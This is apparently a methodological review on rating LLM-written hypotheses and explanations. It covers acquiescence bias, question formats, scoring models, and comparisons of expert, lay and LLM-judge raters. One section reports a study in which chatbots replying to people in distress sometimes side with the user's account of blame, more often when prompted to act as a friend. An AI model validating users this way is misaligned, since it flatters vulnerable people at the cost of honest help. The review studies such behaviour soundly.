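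One of the statements falsely claimed that, two days before the 2016 election, the FBI director told Congress that new emails had changed his conclusion that Hillary Clinton should face no charges. Of the respondents who saw it, 44% accepted it. Others saw the correct version, which said the emails had *not* changed his conclusion, and only 11% of them rejected it. A researcher who used the false version would report four times as many believers in the false claim as one who used the correct version.

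Saris and colleagues describe three explanations of acquiescence, each with some supporting evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and avoid friction. Some take the statement for the researcher's view and defer to it. Others satisfice, doing just enough to produce an answer. People tend to look for reasons why a statement might be true before they look for reasons why it might be false, so those who stop early tend to agree. Satisficing seems the most worrying of the three for LLM-written hypotheses, because these often include a supporting reason.

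A replication suggests that carelessness explains much of the gap between the two wordings. In August 2025, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated the questions about the 2016 election (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). The average gap, which was 14.7 percentage points in the original survey, was 11.7 points on the same online platform and 4.9 points on a panel with better respondents.

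On the cheaper platform, people who claimed postgraduate degrees showed the largest gap, even among respondents who had passed every attention check. On the better panel, where each person's stated education could be checked against the company's records, the link with education disappeared. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the link on the cheaper platform. A study that recruits self-described experts through an open platform could therefore get some of its worst ratings from them.

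Acquiescence raises the endorsement rate and lowers discrimination. The strict panel from the previous section endorses 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If 10% of its answers become automatic yeses, its hit rate rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and its false-alarm rate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. In a set that is half true, the share of endorsed hypotheses that are true falls from 80% to about 75%. An automatic yes carries no information about the hypothesis, so adjusting the cutoff later cannot recover what the rater might have known.

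### Agree/disagree or item-specific

An agree/disagree question presents a statement, such as "My health is excellent", and asks how much the respondent agrees. An **item-specific** question asks about the same thing directly, as in "How would you rate your health?", with answers from "excellent" to "bad".

*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) describes the extra work that agree/disagree questions require of respondents. Suppose the statement is that medical researchers work extremely hard to protect participants' data, and a respondent thinks they work pretty hard. The respondent must compare "pretty hard" with "extremely hard", decide whether the difference amounts to agreement, and then choose how strongly to agree. Two people with the same opinion can give opposite answers. A rater who thinks surprise slightly increases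 clicks faces the same problem with the hypothesis that surprise *greatly* increases them.

Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which uses probability samples in each participating country. Respondents answered three questions on a topic in the main interview. About an hour later they answered questions on the same three matters again, and random subgroups received different formats. From the correlations among the answers, the researchers estimated two properties of each question. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from the person's opinion and not from a personal habit of using that format. Multiplying the two gives the question's quality, where 1 is perfect:

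| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat and consult patients | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually"; 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| Whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 14 | 0.21 | 0.48 with "usually"; 0.20 with "rarely" |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 (from "not at all true" to "very true") |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85–0.89; 0.76–0.77 when repeated | 0.48–0.51 with 5 points; 0.44–0.47 with 7 |
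| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.44–0.47 with 5 points; 0.21–0.35 with 7 or 11 |

The repeated question on admitting immigrants is a useful control. Item-specific questions lost some quality when they came second, as the agree/disagree questions did, but most of the quality gap between the two formats remained. Most of that gap came from validity. One five-point agree item had a reliability of 0.92 but a validity of only 0.55, which gives a quality of 0.51. Acquiescence would produce this pattern, but so would stable differences in how people use the scale, and Saris and colleagues could not distinguish between the two.

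The row on whether doctors keep the truth from patients matters most for hypothesis ratings. Saris and colleagues think the item-specific question did badly there because respondents did not know what doctors withhold. Better response options cannot make up for a rater's lack of knowledge. "Quality" in this table measures how well an answer reflects what the respondent thinks, not whether the answer is accurate, so a confidently mistaken rater could give answers of perfect quality.

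**Evidence for agree/disagree scales.** *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared agree/disagree and item-specific questions about political efficacy, the feeling that one can influence politics, in the 2012 American National Election Study. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. The SOM Institute (2023) did find poorer data with agree/disagree options in a Swedish test, but judged that acquiescence was probably not the reason.

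Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments. Three found higher validity for item-specific questions, six found no consistent difference, and none favoured agree/disagree. On reliability, five favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree/disagree and two found no difference. Four found more acquiescence with agree/disagree questions, and four found no clear difference. The paired questions often differed in other ways, such as answer order, so some of these results may not be due to the format. On balance, the item-specific form is the better default, but the average benefit is probably smaller than in the European figures.

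### What a four-point scale does

Many hypothesis studies use a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with no midpoint, which makes undecided raters pick a side. Suppose 30 of 100 raters believe a hypothesis, 30 disbelieve it and 40 are undecided. With a midpoint, 30% agree. Without one, the reported share who agree is 58% if 70% of the undecided raters choose "agree", and 42% if only 30% of them do.

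It is unclear whether undecided people tend to agree or disagree when a scale has no midpoint. The studies reviewed in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) found more acquiescence and fewer extreme answers when a scale had a midpoint. The greater acquiescence would make sense if undecided people tend to disagree when they have to choose. The review also cites a finding that four points improve reliability on scales that run from nothing to a maximum, whereas two, three or five points do so on scales with opposite poles, such as agree/disagree. Four points would therefore better suit a question about strength of support, with answers such as "none", "weak", "moderate" and "strong".

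A geneticist who finds the evidence for a hypothesis evenly balanced can choose the midpoint of a scale, but a colleague from another field who has no basis for an opinion needs a "cannot judge" option. If 45 raters agree, 15 disagree and 40 cannot judge, endorsement is 45% of all raters but 75% of those who gave a judgement, so a study needs to report both. Hill and Roberts treated "don't know" as not agreeing in one analysis and as half an agreement in another.

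Researchers disagree about whether to offer a "not sure" option. DeCastellarnau reports that many authors think it produces less complete and less valid data, because people use it to avoid thinking, but that studies have found conflicting effects on quality. Offering it does not prevent acquiescence either. Cruz and colleagues included "Not sure" for a random part of each sample, and on the better panel the wording effect was strongest when the option was available. For hypotheses in a specialist field, it still seems worth including, since a forced guess is indistinguishable from an informed judgement in the data.

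Merging the two agreeing answers discards the distinction raters made between them. In the earlier four-point example, only "strongly agree" was evidence that a hypothesis was true. The distinction will not always be so useful, because raters interpret "strongly" differently. Saris and colleagues note that some people use it to express an extreme position and others to express certainty about a moderate one. Someone sure that a hypothesis is half right might therefore answer "strongly disagree". Researchers who want to know how certain the raters are should ask them separately about certainty.

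### Averages and ordinal models

Many papers code the four answers as 4, 3, 2 and 1 and report the mean. This assumes that the step from "disagree" to "agree" is the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Suppose one hypothesis receives two "strongly agree" and two "disagree" ratings, and another receives four "agree" ratings. Both average 3, but the second should rank higher if the step from "disagree" to "agree" is the larger of the two, and lower if it is the smaller.

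An ordinal model, also known as a cumulative-link model, uses only the order of the answers and estimates the spacing from the data. It treats believability as a continuous quantity that three thresholds, *τ*₁ < *τ*₂ < *τ*₃, divide into four answers. The probability that a rater answers at or below category *k* is

*P*(answer ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τ*ₖ − *η*)

where *η* is the believability of the hypothesis and Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given value, which makes it the inverse of *z*.

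Of the 100 false hypotheses in the four-point example, 10 received "strongly disagree", 35 "disagree" or lower, and 80 "agree" or lower. Setting *η* at 0 for false hypotheses puts the thresholds at about −1.28, −0.39 and 0.84. The steps are therefore unequal, since "disagree" covers 0.90 standard deviations of believability and "agree" covers 1.23. Fitting the model to the true and false hypotheses together puts the true ones about 0.6 higher, which is an estimate of *d*′ that uses all three thresholds.

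The model can also include separate thresholds for each rater, so that a lenient rater doesn't inflate the scores of the hypotheses they happened to rate. However, *η* still measures how believable a hypothesis is, not whether it is true.

### Reversed statements

A researcher who keeps the agree/disagree form can ask about each hypothesis and its reverse. Hill and Roberts propose a simple correction. If the share who accept the statement is *S* and the share who reject its reverse is *R*, then

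belief = (*S* + *R*)/2

acquiescence = (*S* − *R*)/2

For the false claim about the FBI director, this puts belief at 27.5% and the bias at 16.5 points. The correction assumes that acquiescence is equally strong for both versions, which Hill and Roberts say they did not test.

Giving each respondent only one of two opposite versions of a question measures the average bias but does not identify who is acquiescing. Giving the same raters both versions can identify them. If 70% endorse "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks" and 50% endorse "headlines that mention surprise get fewer clicks", at least 20% must have endorsed both. Rejecting both is not a contradiction, since surprise might have no effect. The versions need to be far apart on the form, or raters will notice the repetition and match their second answer to their first. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting a gap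 of at least 20 minutes.

Exact reversals are hard to write. In the question with the most striking result, 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails, while 22% rejected the reverse. But the reversed statement also included the words "kept to himself", and Hill and Roberts excluded the question from the 35 they considered exact reversals. The overall result did not depend on inexact reversals, since the average bias was slightly larger for exact reversals (8.9 points) than for the others (7.3).

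The one question with the opposite result concerned the September 11 attacks. The original statement was that US officials had planned the attacks, and the reversed statement was that officials had tried to prevent them. A person can doubt that officials tried to prevent the attacks without believing that officials planned them. The same mistake is easy to make with causal hypotheses, because a person can deny that inflammation is *the* cause of a disease's progress and still believe it is one of several causes.

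The low quality of the "rarely" items in the European experiments suggests that negative wording can itself make an item worse. Saris and colleagues also object that averaging a statement with its reverse puts people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale, although nobody knows what they believe. For hypothesis ratings, it may be better to report how many raters endorsed both versions and repeat the analysis without them. The repeat analysis would still include raters who believe a false hypothesis and consistently reject its reverse.

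### Choosing between rivals

Cruz and colleagues prefer to show people two opposing statements and ask which is more likely to be true. A tendency to say yes cannot affect the answer, because neither option is a yes. This format also makes panels easier to compare. Under the assumptions behind *d*′, if one hypothesis in each pair is true and the other false, the lenient panel from the previous section would pick the true one about 68% of the time and the strict panel about 88%.

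Raters who cannot decide may still take the first option, so the order of the options should vary at random. The 2020 American National Election Study used the two-statement format and always showed the statements in the same order, but it did vary the order of the answers to its follow-up question about confidence. Of the people who said that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election, 24% were "extremely" confident when that answer came last and 32% when it came first.

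The result of a forced choice also depends on the rival hypotheses offered. Hill and Roberts turned a true/false question about whether a US health law had created "death panels" into a choice among three descriptions of the law. Of the respondents who had endorsed the rumour in the original format, 19.7% now chose another false option, that the law had nationalised healthcare. A weak rival can make any hypothesis look good, and if every option is false, raters must choose a false one unless they can answer "none of these". Forced choice also doesn't stop raters from preferring the better-written hypothesis, and may make this worse by setting a polished text directly beside a plain one.

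### Probabilities and the Brier score

Asking for a probability avoids the question of what "agree" means, and it produces answers that researchers can score. The usual measure is the **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For *n* hypotheses, it is

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *f*ᵢ is the stated probability that hypothesis *i* is true, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0 is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Raters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, so exaggeration does not pay.

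Suppose three people rate ten hypotheses, of which four are true:

- Ana gives every hypothesis 80% and scores (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64)/10 = 0.40.
- Ben gives every hypothesis 40% and scores (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16)/10 = 0.24.
- Cleo gives 70% to the four true hypotheses and two of the false ones, and 20% to the other four. Her score is (4 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.04)/10 = 0.15.

Ben gets a better Brier score than Ana because he has a better idea of how many hypotheses are true, although neither can tell one hypothesis from another. The difference between their scores, 0.16, is the square of Ana's 40-point overestimate. The Brier score thus combines discrimination with calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so a good score alone does not show that a rater can pick out the true hypotheses.

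Asking for probabilities does not remove acquiescence. In several surveys, Hill and Roberts asked for probabilities from 0 to 100 and paid for accuracy, and US answers still shifted by between 6 and 46 points with the wording. The largest shift was on whether a budget proposal would cut spending on food stamps by more or by less than $60 billion, where the average probabilities for "more" and "less" added up to about 146%. The payments were small, at 10 cents a round, but the result suggests that people tend to agree with whichever statement they are shown even when agreeing earns them nothing. Asking raters to divide 100 points between a hypothesis and its rivals would at least make the probabilities add up to 100%.

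### One question in four formats

"Do you agree that this explains the pattern?" is a poor question even before anyone chooses a scale. A rater might say yes because the pattern seems real, because the hypothesis would account for it, or because it seems to be the main cause. Here are four alternatives for the hypothesis that mentioning surprise brings headlines more clicks:

| Format | Question | What an answer shows | What it leaves open |
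|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | How much does mentioning surprise increase clicks? Not at all, slightly, moderately, greatly, or cannot judge | How large the rater thinks the effect is | Whether the rater is right |
| Reversed pair | Do you agree that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks? Much later: do you agree that they get fewer? | Whether the answer depends on what the statement says | Mistakes that the rater makes consistently |
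| Forced choice | Which increases clicks more: mentioning surprise, or asking the reader a direct question? | Which hypothesis the rater finds more believable | Whether either is true, and whether the wording decided it |
| Probability | How likely is it that, across 1,000 new pairs of headlines, those mentioning surprise win more often than they lose? | How confident the rater is in a specific prediction | Whether that confidence is justified, until someone counts the clicks |

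The Upworthy data supported only one of the two hypotheses in the forced choice, the one about surprise. A rater who says yes to everything would endorse both on an agreement scale, but the forced choice would make that rater pick one, and that answer would be either right or wrong.

### From opinions to hypotheses

None of these experiments asked people to judge LLM-written hypotheses. The closest are the factual questions in Hill and Roberts, which have correct answers and give some reason to expect more acquiescence for hypotheses than for ordinary opinions. Hill and Roberts suggest that people may fall back on agreement when a topic is new to them, and new hypotheses are unfamiliar by design. Their Chinese respondents showed an average of 4.7 points more bias than their American ones, perhaps because many of the conspiracy theories concerned the United States and were less familiar to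 them. By contrast, Cruz and colleagues found no significant wording effect on their better panel when they asked about a widely publicised rumour that immigrants were eating pets in Ohio.

Acquiescence bias could be weaker in expert raters than in survey respondents, because experts usually know the field and many have a professional habit of looking for flaws. But they may rate dozens of similar statements in one sitting, which encourages satisficing. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found that the size of the bias varies with the sample and with what is being measured, so a figure from a political survey is not a safe correction for a panel of biologists.

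Wording matters for LLM judges too. An earlier test of acquiescence in language models turned survey items into yes/no questions by adding "don't you agree" or "wouldn't you agree". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* objects that a yes to such a question may not clearly mean agreement, and that the negative phrasing changes how people answer. Researchers can measure acquiescence in their own study, whether the raters are people or models, by showing a random half of them the reverse of each hypothesis.

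## Expert, lay and LLM raters compared

Researchers who have designed a good rating form must still choose who fills it in. Experts know more than lay raters but are scarce, and LLM judges are cheap enough to rate everything. Several research groups have given the same output to more than one kind of rater, and these comparisons can show what expertise adds and where a cheaper rater would do.

### Scientists rating hypotheses from their own papers

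*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey so far of scientists' views of LLM-written hypotheses. The survey used 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each preprint's research question and background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses, and 26 LLMs then proposed their own. Each author received five of the LLM hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt.

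The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. Participants had to pass a test on the rating criteria, and the researchers dropped careless submissions, such as those finished in under two minutes with the same rating throughout. The screening excluded 22.1% of responses and left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. The 6% participation rate would be a problem if AI enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Respondents did not differ from non-respondents in age, publications, citations or past use of AI in their research, but nobody knows what the non-respondents thought of AI.

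More senior scientists were slightly less willing to adopt the hypotheses, although they rated the quality no differently. For hypotheses with the same quality ratings, willingness was 0.16 points lower on the nine-point scale among the most cited scientists in a field than among the least cited. The difference was about 0.5 points in social science and less than 0.1 in biology. A senior scientist may believe a hypothesis but have no time for it, so asking raters whether they would adopt a hypothesis is a poor way to find out whether they think it is true.

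### Belief in one's own ideas

Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between two texts, a score that approaches 1 as their meanings converge. When one hypothesis scored 0.1 higher than another, the same scientist rated it about 0.34 points more probable and 0.23 points more feasible, but 0.32 points less novel.

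One possible explanation is that authors tend to publish hypotheses that their data supported, so an LLM hypothesis close to the published one is probably also supported by data the author has seen. In that case, resemblance would be evidence that a hypothesis is true. Another is that people find their own ideas convincing because they are their own. Authors were also more willing to adopt hypotheses like theirs when the quality ratings were equal, which looks like self-preference, though their laboratories may simply have been equipped for that kind of work.

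The survey cannot separate these explanations because nobody checked the hypotheses against outcomes. Preprints whose results contradicted their authors' expectations would make a useful test. If those authors still rated hypotheses like their failed ones as more probable, self-preference would be the better explanation.

The "probability of being true" question asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true without experimental validation. Bao and colleagues say the LLM judges used the same rubric as the scientists. The LLM judges' instructions define this probability as how "believable" a hypothesis sounds and add that a probable one "should be intuitive", which is close to the definition of plausibility. A rater who followed these instructions exactly would give a low score to a true but counterintuitive hypothesis.

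These ratings are good evidence of what informed specialists believe, but weaker evidence for comparing two LLMs, because a model whose hypotheses match what the author already thinks will get higher probability ratings whether or not the author is right.

### Experts and laypeople on the same explanations

Bao and colleagues surveyed only specialists, so their results do not show how laypeople would have answered. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared 9 AI experts with 11 laypeople. The raters read dialogues in which a user asked why a system had made a prediction, such as a high risk of diabetes. Each dialogue came with two answers based on the same output from an explanation method. One was a filled-in template, and GPT-4o wrote the other. Raters used a 1-to-5 scale to indicate how far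 they agreed that each answer was accurate and grounded in the data they had been shown.

| Mean rating for factual correctness | Template | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts clearly rated the LLM's answers as less accurate. According to the paper's abstract, laypeople rated them as more accurate, but the 0.2-point difference in their ratings could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42).

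Experts and laypeople gave the LLM's answers almost the same average score, but experts scored the templates higher than laypeople did. The experts' scores for the templates are probably closer to the truth, because a template restates what the explanation method produced and so should be accurate. Laypeople may have marked the templates down for their wording, which Feustel and colleagues admit was sometimes technical and unpolished. Both groups found the LLM's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates.

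Ratings of the LLM's answers and the template answers differed most for SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier for users, and the LLM sometimes interpreted the bars the usual way round despite instructions. Experts rated the LLM's answers 2.35 and the templates 4.55. Laypeople rated them 3.29 and 3.91, a difference that was not statistically significant, and preferred the LLM's answers overall. When the LLM only had to rephrase a text explanation, neither group saw a difference in accuracy. Experts therefore did better than laypeople when spotting the errors required some knowledge of the method.

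Individual raters were much less consistent than these averages suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople on factual correctness, even among the three most consistent raters in each group. On coherence it was 0.47 and 0.49. Agreement may have been low partly because experts gave the templates nearly full marks, and alpha, like kappa, is low when most answers are the same. The study was also small, with only three experts and four laypeople rating all 20 dialogues, and its significance tests treated many ratings from the same person as independent.

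### What lay raters miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether chatbot replies to people in distress soothed the user, reframed the situation, or sided with the user by accepting their account of who or what was to blame. Two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies. Ninety-four members of the public coded the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three ratings per reply. Two LLM judges also coded the replies.

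| Comparison | Statistic | Soothing | Reframing | Siding with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Single lay raters with each other | ICC(2,1) | 0.27–0.29 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Each LLM judge with expert average | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
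| One LLM judge with the other | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. ICC(2,1), an intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between items, counting differences in raters' leniency as error. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement, and they usually give similar values for the same pair of raters, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.27 is too large to be due to the choice of statistic.

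It may seem odd that lay raters matched the experts better than they matched each other. The comparison with experts uses averages, and averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. If single ratings have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

By the Spearman–Brown formula, with *r* = 0.27, the average of three lay ratings has a reliability of 0.53, and eleven raters are needed to reach 0.80. With *r* = 0.08, 46 are needed. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so averaging more ratings would not remove a misunderstanding that most laypeople share.

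The same caution applies to the LLM judges. Their ratings of siding with the user agreed more with the expert average than the experts' ratings agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts, since an average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. The two judges also agreed with each other at 0.75 on the behaviour that divided the experts most, but they may share the same errors.

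Chi and colleagues report that a majority of lay raters caught only 60% of the cases in which both experts saw the reply siding with the user (18 of 30). They call this a blind spot. Their figures allow a closer look, with the experts' shared verdict as the reference standard:

| Behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.31 | −0.43 |
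| Reframing | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Siding with the user | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.33 | 0.41 |

Discrimination was almost the same for all three behaviours, but the criterion differed. Lay raters readily said that a reply was soothing but were reluctant to say that it took sides. Clearer instructions, or a rule that flags a reply on one vote out of three, might therefore recover many of the missed cases, but with more false alarms. This result is tentative because there were only 30 positive cases, and it excludes every case on which the two experts disagreed.

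General questions about quality did not reveal that the chatbot was taking the user's side. The researchers prompted it to answer as a friend, as a therapist or with no role. It took the user's side more often as a friend than as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two about equally helpful. The raters did better when asked about a specific behaviour, and laypeople would probably also do better when asked about a specific flaw in a hypothesis.

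### LLM judges and the limits of correlation

*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares specialist and LLM ratings of advice for rice farmers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice from an analysis of 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan, and revised it ten times. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLMs rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility.

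The LLM panel's average scores correlated with the scientists' at between 0.72 and 0.94, depending on the criterion. But the LLMs' scores were 1.42 to 2.27 points higher on every criterion, a large gap on a scale with a six-point range. Reporting only the correlations would make the LLMs look like good substitutes for the scientists despite this gap.

Correlation misses such a gap because it subtracts each set's average before measuring whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose experts score three pieces of advice 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if a score of 4 or higher counts as acceptable, the experts accept one piece and the judge accepts all three.

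Lin's concordance correlation coefficient includes the gap between the averages:

*ρ*c = 2*s*xy/[*s*x² + *s*y² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²]

where *s*xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores, *s*x² and *s*y² are their variances, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. In the example, the variances and the covariance are all 2/3 and the averages differ by 2, so the coefficient is (4/3)/(4/3 + 4) = 0.25. For the rice advice it was between 0.04 and 0.38. On scientific credibility, the criterion closest to accuracy, the correlation was 0.94 and the concordance 0.28.

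Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can still rank versions, since adding a constant to every score does not change their order. The LLMs did roughly identify the best version, as their average score peaked at the fourth revision and the scientists' at the third. But the gap between the panels was not constant. From the original to the last revision, the scientists' average fell from 3.68 to 2.64, while the LLMs' rose from 4.78 to 5.18. A researcher with only the LLM scores would conclude that ten revisions had improved the advice, but the scientists rated it worse than the original.

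Agreement with the scientists also depended on which LLM was the judge. Scores from the best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, peaked within one revision of the scientists' scores on seven of eight measures. Scores from the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. Nobody tried the advice in a field, so even the scientists' scores record only professional opinion.

LLM judges sometimes score hypotheses lower than experts do. In the evaluation of *HypER*, ten medical and biomedical experts gave the system's hypotheses higher marks than the LLM judge did on all four criteria. The gap was widest for feasibility, which the experts rated 4.22 and the LLM rated 3.20 on a five-point scale. Researchers therefore have to measure the gap in each setting rather than subtract a standard amount from LLM scores to correct for leniency.

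The experts' and the judge's feasibility rankings were almost unrelated, yet the ordinary correlation between their scores for the same 15 examples was 0.38. A few extreme scores can produce such a difference in a small sample, so neither figure is very reliable.

Results for LLM judges are better in tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people who had tutored mathematics for an average of 35 months scored responses that LLMs had also scored. The human and LLM rankings correlated at 0.71 for overall quality. Rank correlation suited the study because it compared responses with one another, but it doesn't measure whether any response was good enough to use.

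The LLM judges did much worse on the scientific hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey. None of the three models' ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any quality, even when the model had web search or a description of the scientist's own ideas. The models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores barely helped.

This contradicts the rice study less than it seems to. Yamaguchi and colleagues correlated the averages of large panels, in which differences between individual raters mostly cancel out. Bao and colleagues correlated single ratings from thousands of scientists, and a judge's ratings cannot account for how generous or strict each scientist is.

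Bao and colleagues also ran a test that removes differences in strictness. They took pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently and checked whether a judge preferred the same one. For the probability that a hypothesis is true, the judges matched the scientists in 43% to 55% of pairs when they scored each hypothesis separately. Some results fell below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because the judges often gave both hypotheses similar scores. When the judges had to choose one of the two, they matched the scientists in 60% or 61% of pairs, but their choices shifted with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question.

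A model trained on the scientists' ratings reached 67% on probability in both biology and social science. It learned to predict what scientists believe, including any preference for their own ideas.

### How well should a judge match an expert?

A correlation of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two scientists' ratings would correlate. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that expert labels should not count as ground truth when experts reasonably disagree, and that an LLM's agreement with experts should be compared with experts' agreement with one another. Bao and colleagues could not make this comparison directly, because they sent each hypothesis only to the scientist whose paper it was based on. As a substitute, they used conference reviews, in which two reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time. But reviewing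 a finished paper is a different task from judging a hypothesis about one's own research.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared all three kinds of rater on 14 tasks from published political science, such as deciding whether a text concerned taxes or attacked an opponent. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, coded 100 texts for each task. Thirteen LLMs coded the same texts with the same written instructions, and 165 crowd workers coded 20 of these texts per task. The students did no practice rounds and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained coding team would probably have agreed more often.

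On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61. All but the oldest LLM had agreement scores with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same LLMs scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the LLMs did on both sets of tasks.

Disagreements tended to fall on the same texts. For the more reliable tasks, the LLMs agreed with a student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they did not. Crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and an experiment supports their explanation. Rewriting one task's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the students'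 alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent LLMs also improved, but two small older ones got worse.

These results strongly support using LLMs to label text, at least when the instructions are clear. They do not extend easily to judging hypotheses, because careful reading is enough to tell whether a speech mentions taxes but not whether a hypothesis is true. Better wording can make raters agree on what the hypothesis says, but they may still lack the knowledge to judge it.

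### The case for lay raters and for experts

The most obvious argument for lay raters is that they cost less. For *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), people with three to five years' experience in programming and program repair checked 1,756 explanations of software bugs in 178 hours, or about six minutes per explanation. Two people judged each explanation independently, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed or were unsure. Few research teams could have thousands of hypotheses checked this way in a field where experts charge more or have no time.

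Lay raters are also available in large numbers, which makes it practical to assign them randomly to different forms and reduces noise in the averages. They judge some questions better than experts do. For example, a study of whether patients understand an explanation needs patients as raters, because a doctor may not notice which terms are unfamiliar to them.

Lay raters' main weakness is that they may have nothing to judge by except how convincing the text sounds. In their work on acquiescence, Cruz and colleagues found that crowd platforms also attract careless and fraudulent respondents. Crowd workers' poor performance in political science may partly reflect low effort rather than a lack of ability.

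Experts can notice that a hypothesis conflicts with something it does not mention. The programmers who checked bug explanations found 69.3% of them incorrect, whereas high endorsement rates are common in studies of hypotheses. But the programmers also had unusually good material: the faulty program, the developer's repair and the tests that had exposed the bug. The study had no lay group and no group of experts without these materials, so it is unclear how much of the programmers' success came from expertise and how much from the materials.

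Without such material, experts often disagree. In the *HypER* study, three experts judged how far one scientific paper depended on another, and pairs of them reached an average kappa of 0.37. An LLM agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.43. Another expert in that study gave full marks for feasibility to a hypothesis that a probiotic would reduce respiratory infections in people with Crohn's disease. The system had built this hypothesis on a chain of papers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted with irrelevant ones. The rating was not necessarily a mistake, because a trial of the probiotic may be feasible, but a feasibility score reveals little about the reasoning behind a hypothesis.

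Expertise is also narrow. The AI experts in the study by Feustel and colleagues were well placed to spot a misread SHAP chart, but their work did not qualify them to judge claims about diabetes. A doctorate or job title is therefore a weak criterion for recruiting raters. It is better to identify what a rater would need to know to recognise that a particular hypothesis is false, and to recruit people with that knowledge.

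### Matching raters to hypotheses

**Patterns in ordinary text.** For the hypothesis about surprise in headlines, raters only need to label the headlines, since the hypothesis can then be tested against the click data. LLMs or attentive lay raters can do this with clear instructions, as long as careful human coders check a random sample of the labels.

When a hypothesis is about how people react, such as that a certain phrasing reassures readers, the raters should come from the intended audience and report their own reactions to examples. Asking them whether they agree with the hypothesis would instead produce their theories about how other people react.

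People who rate explanations of a model's behaviour need to understand the method that produced the evidence and see its raw output, because a layperson may not notice a misread chart. Even their ratings do not replace an intervention on the model.

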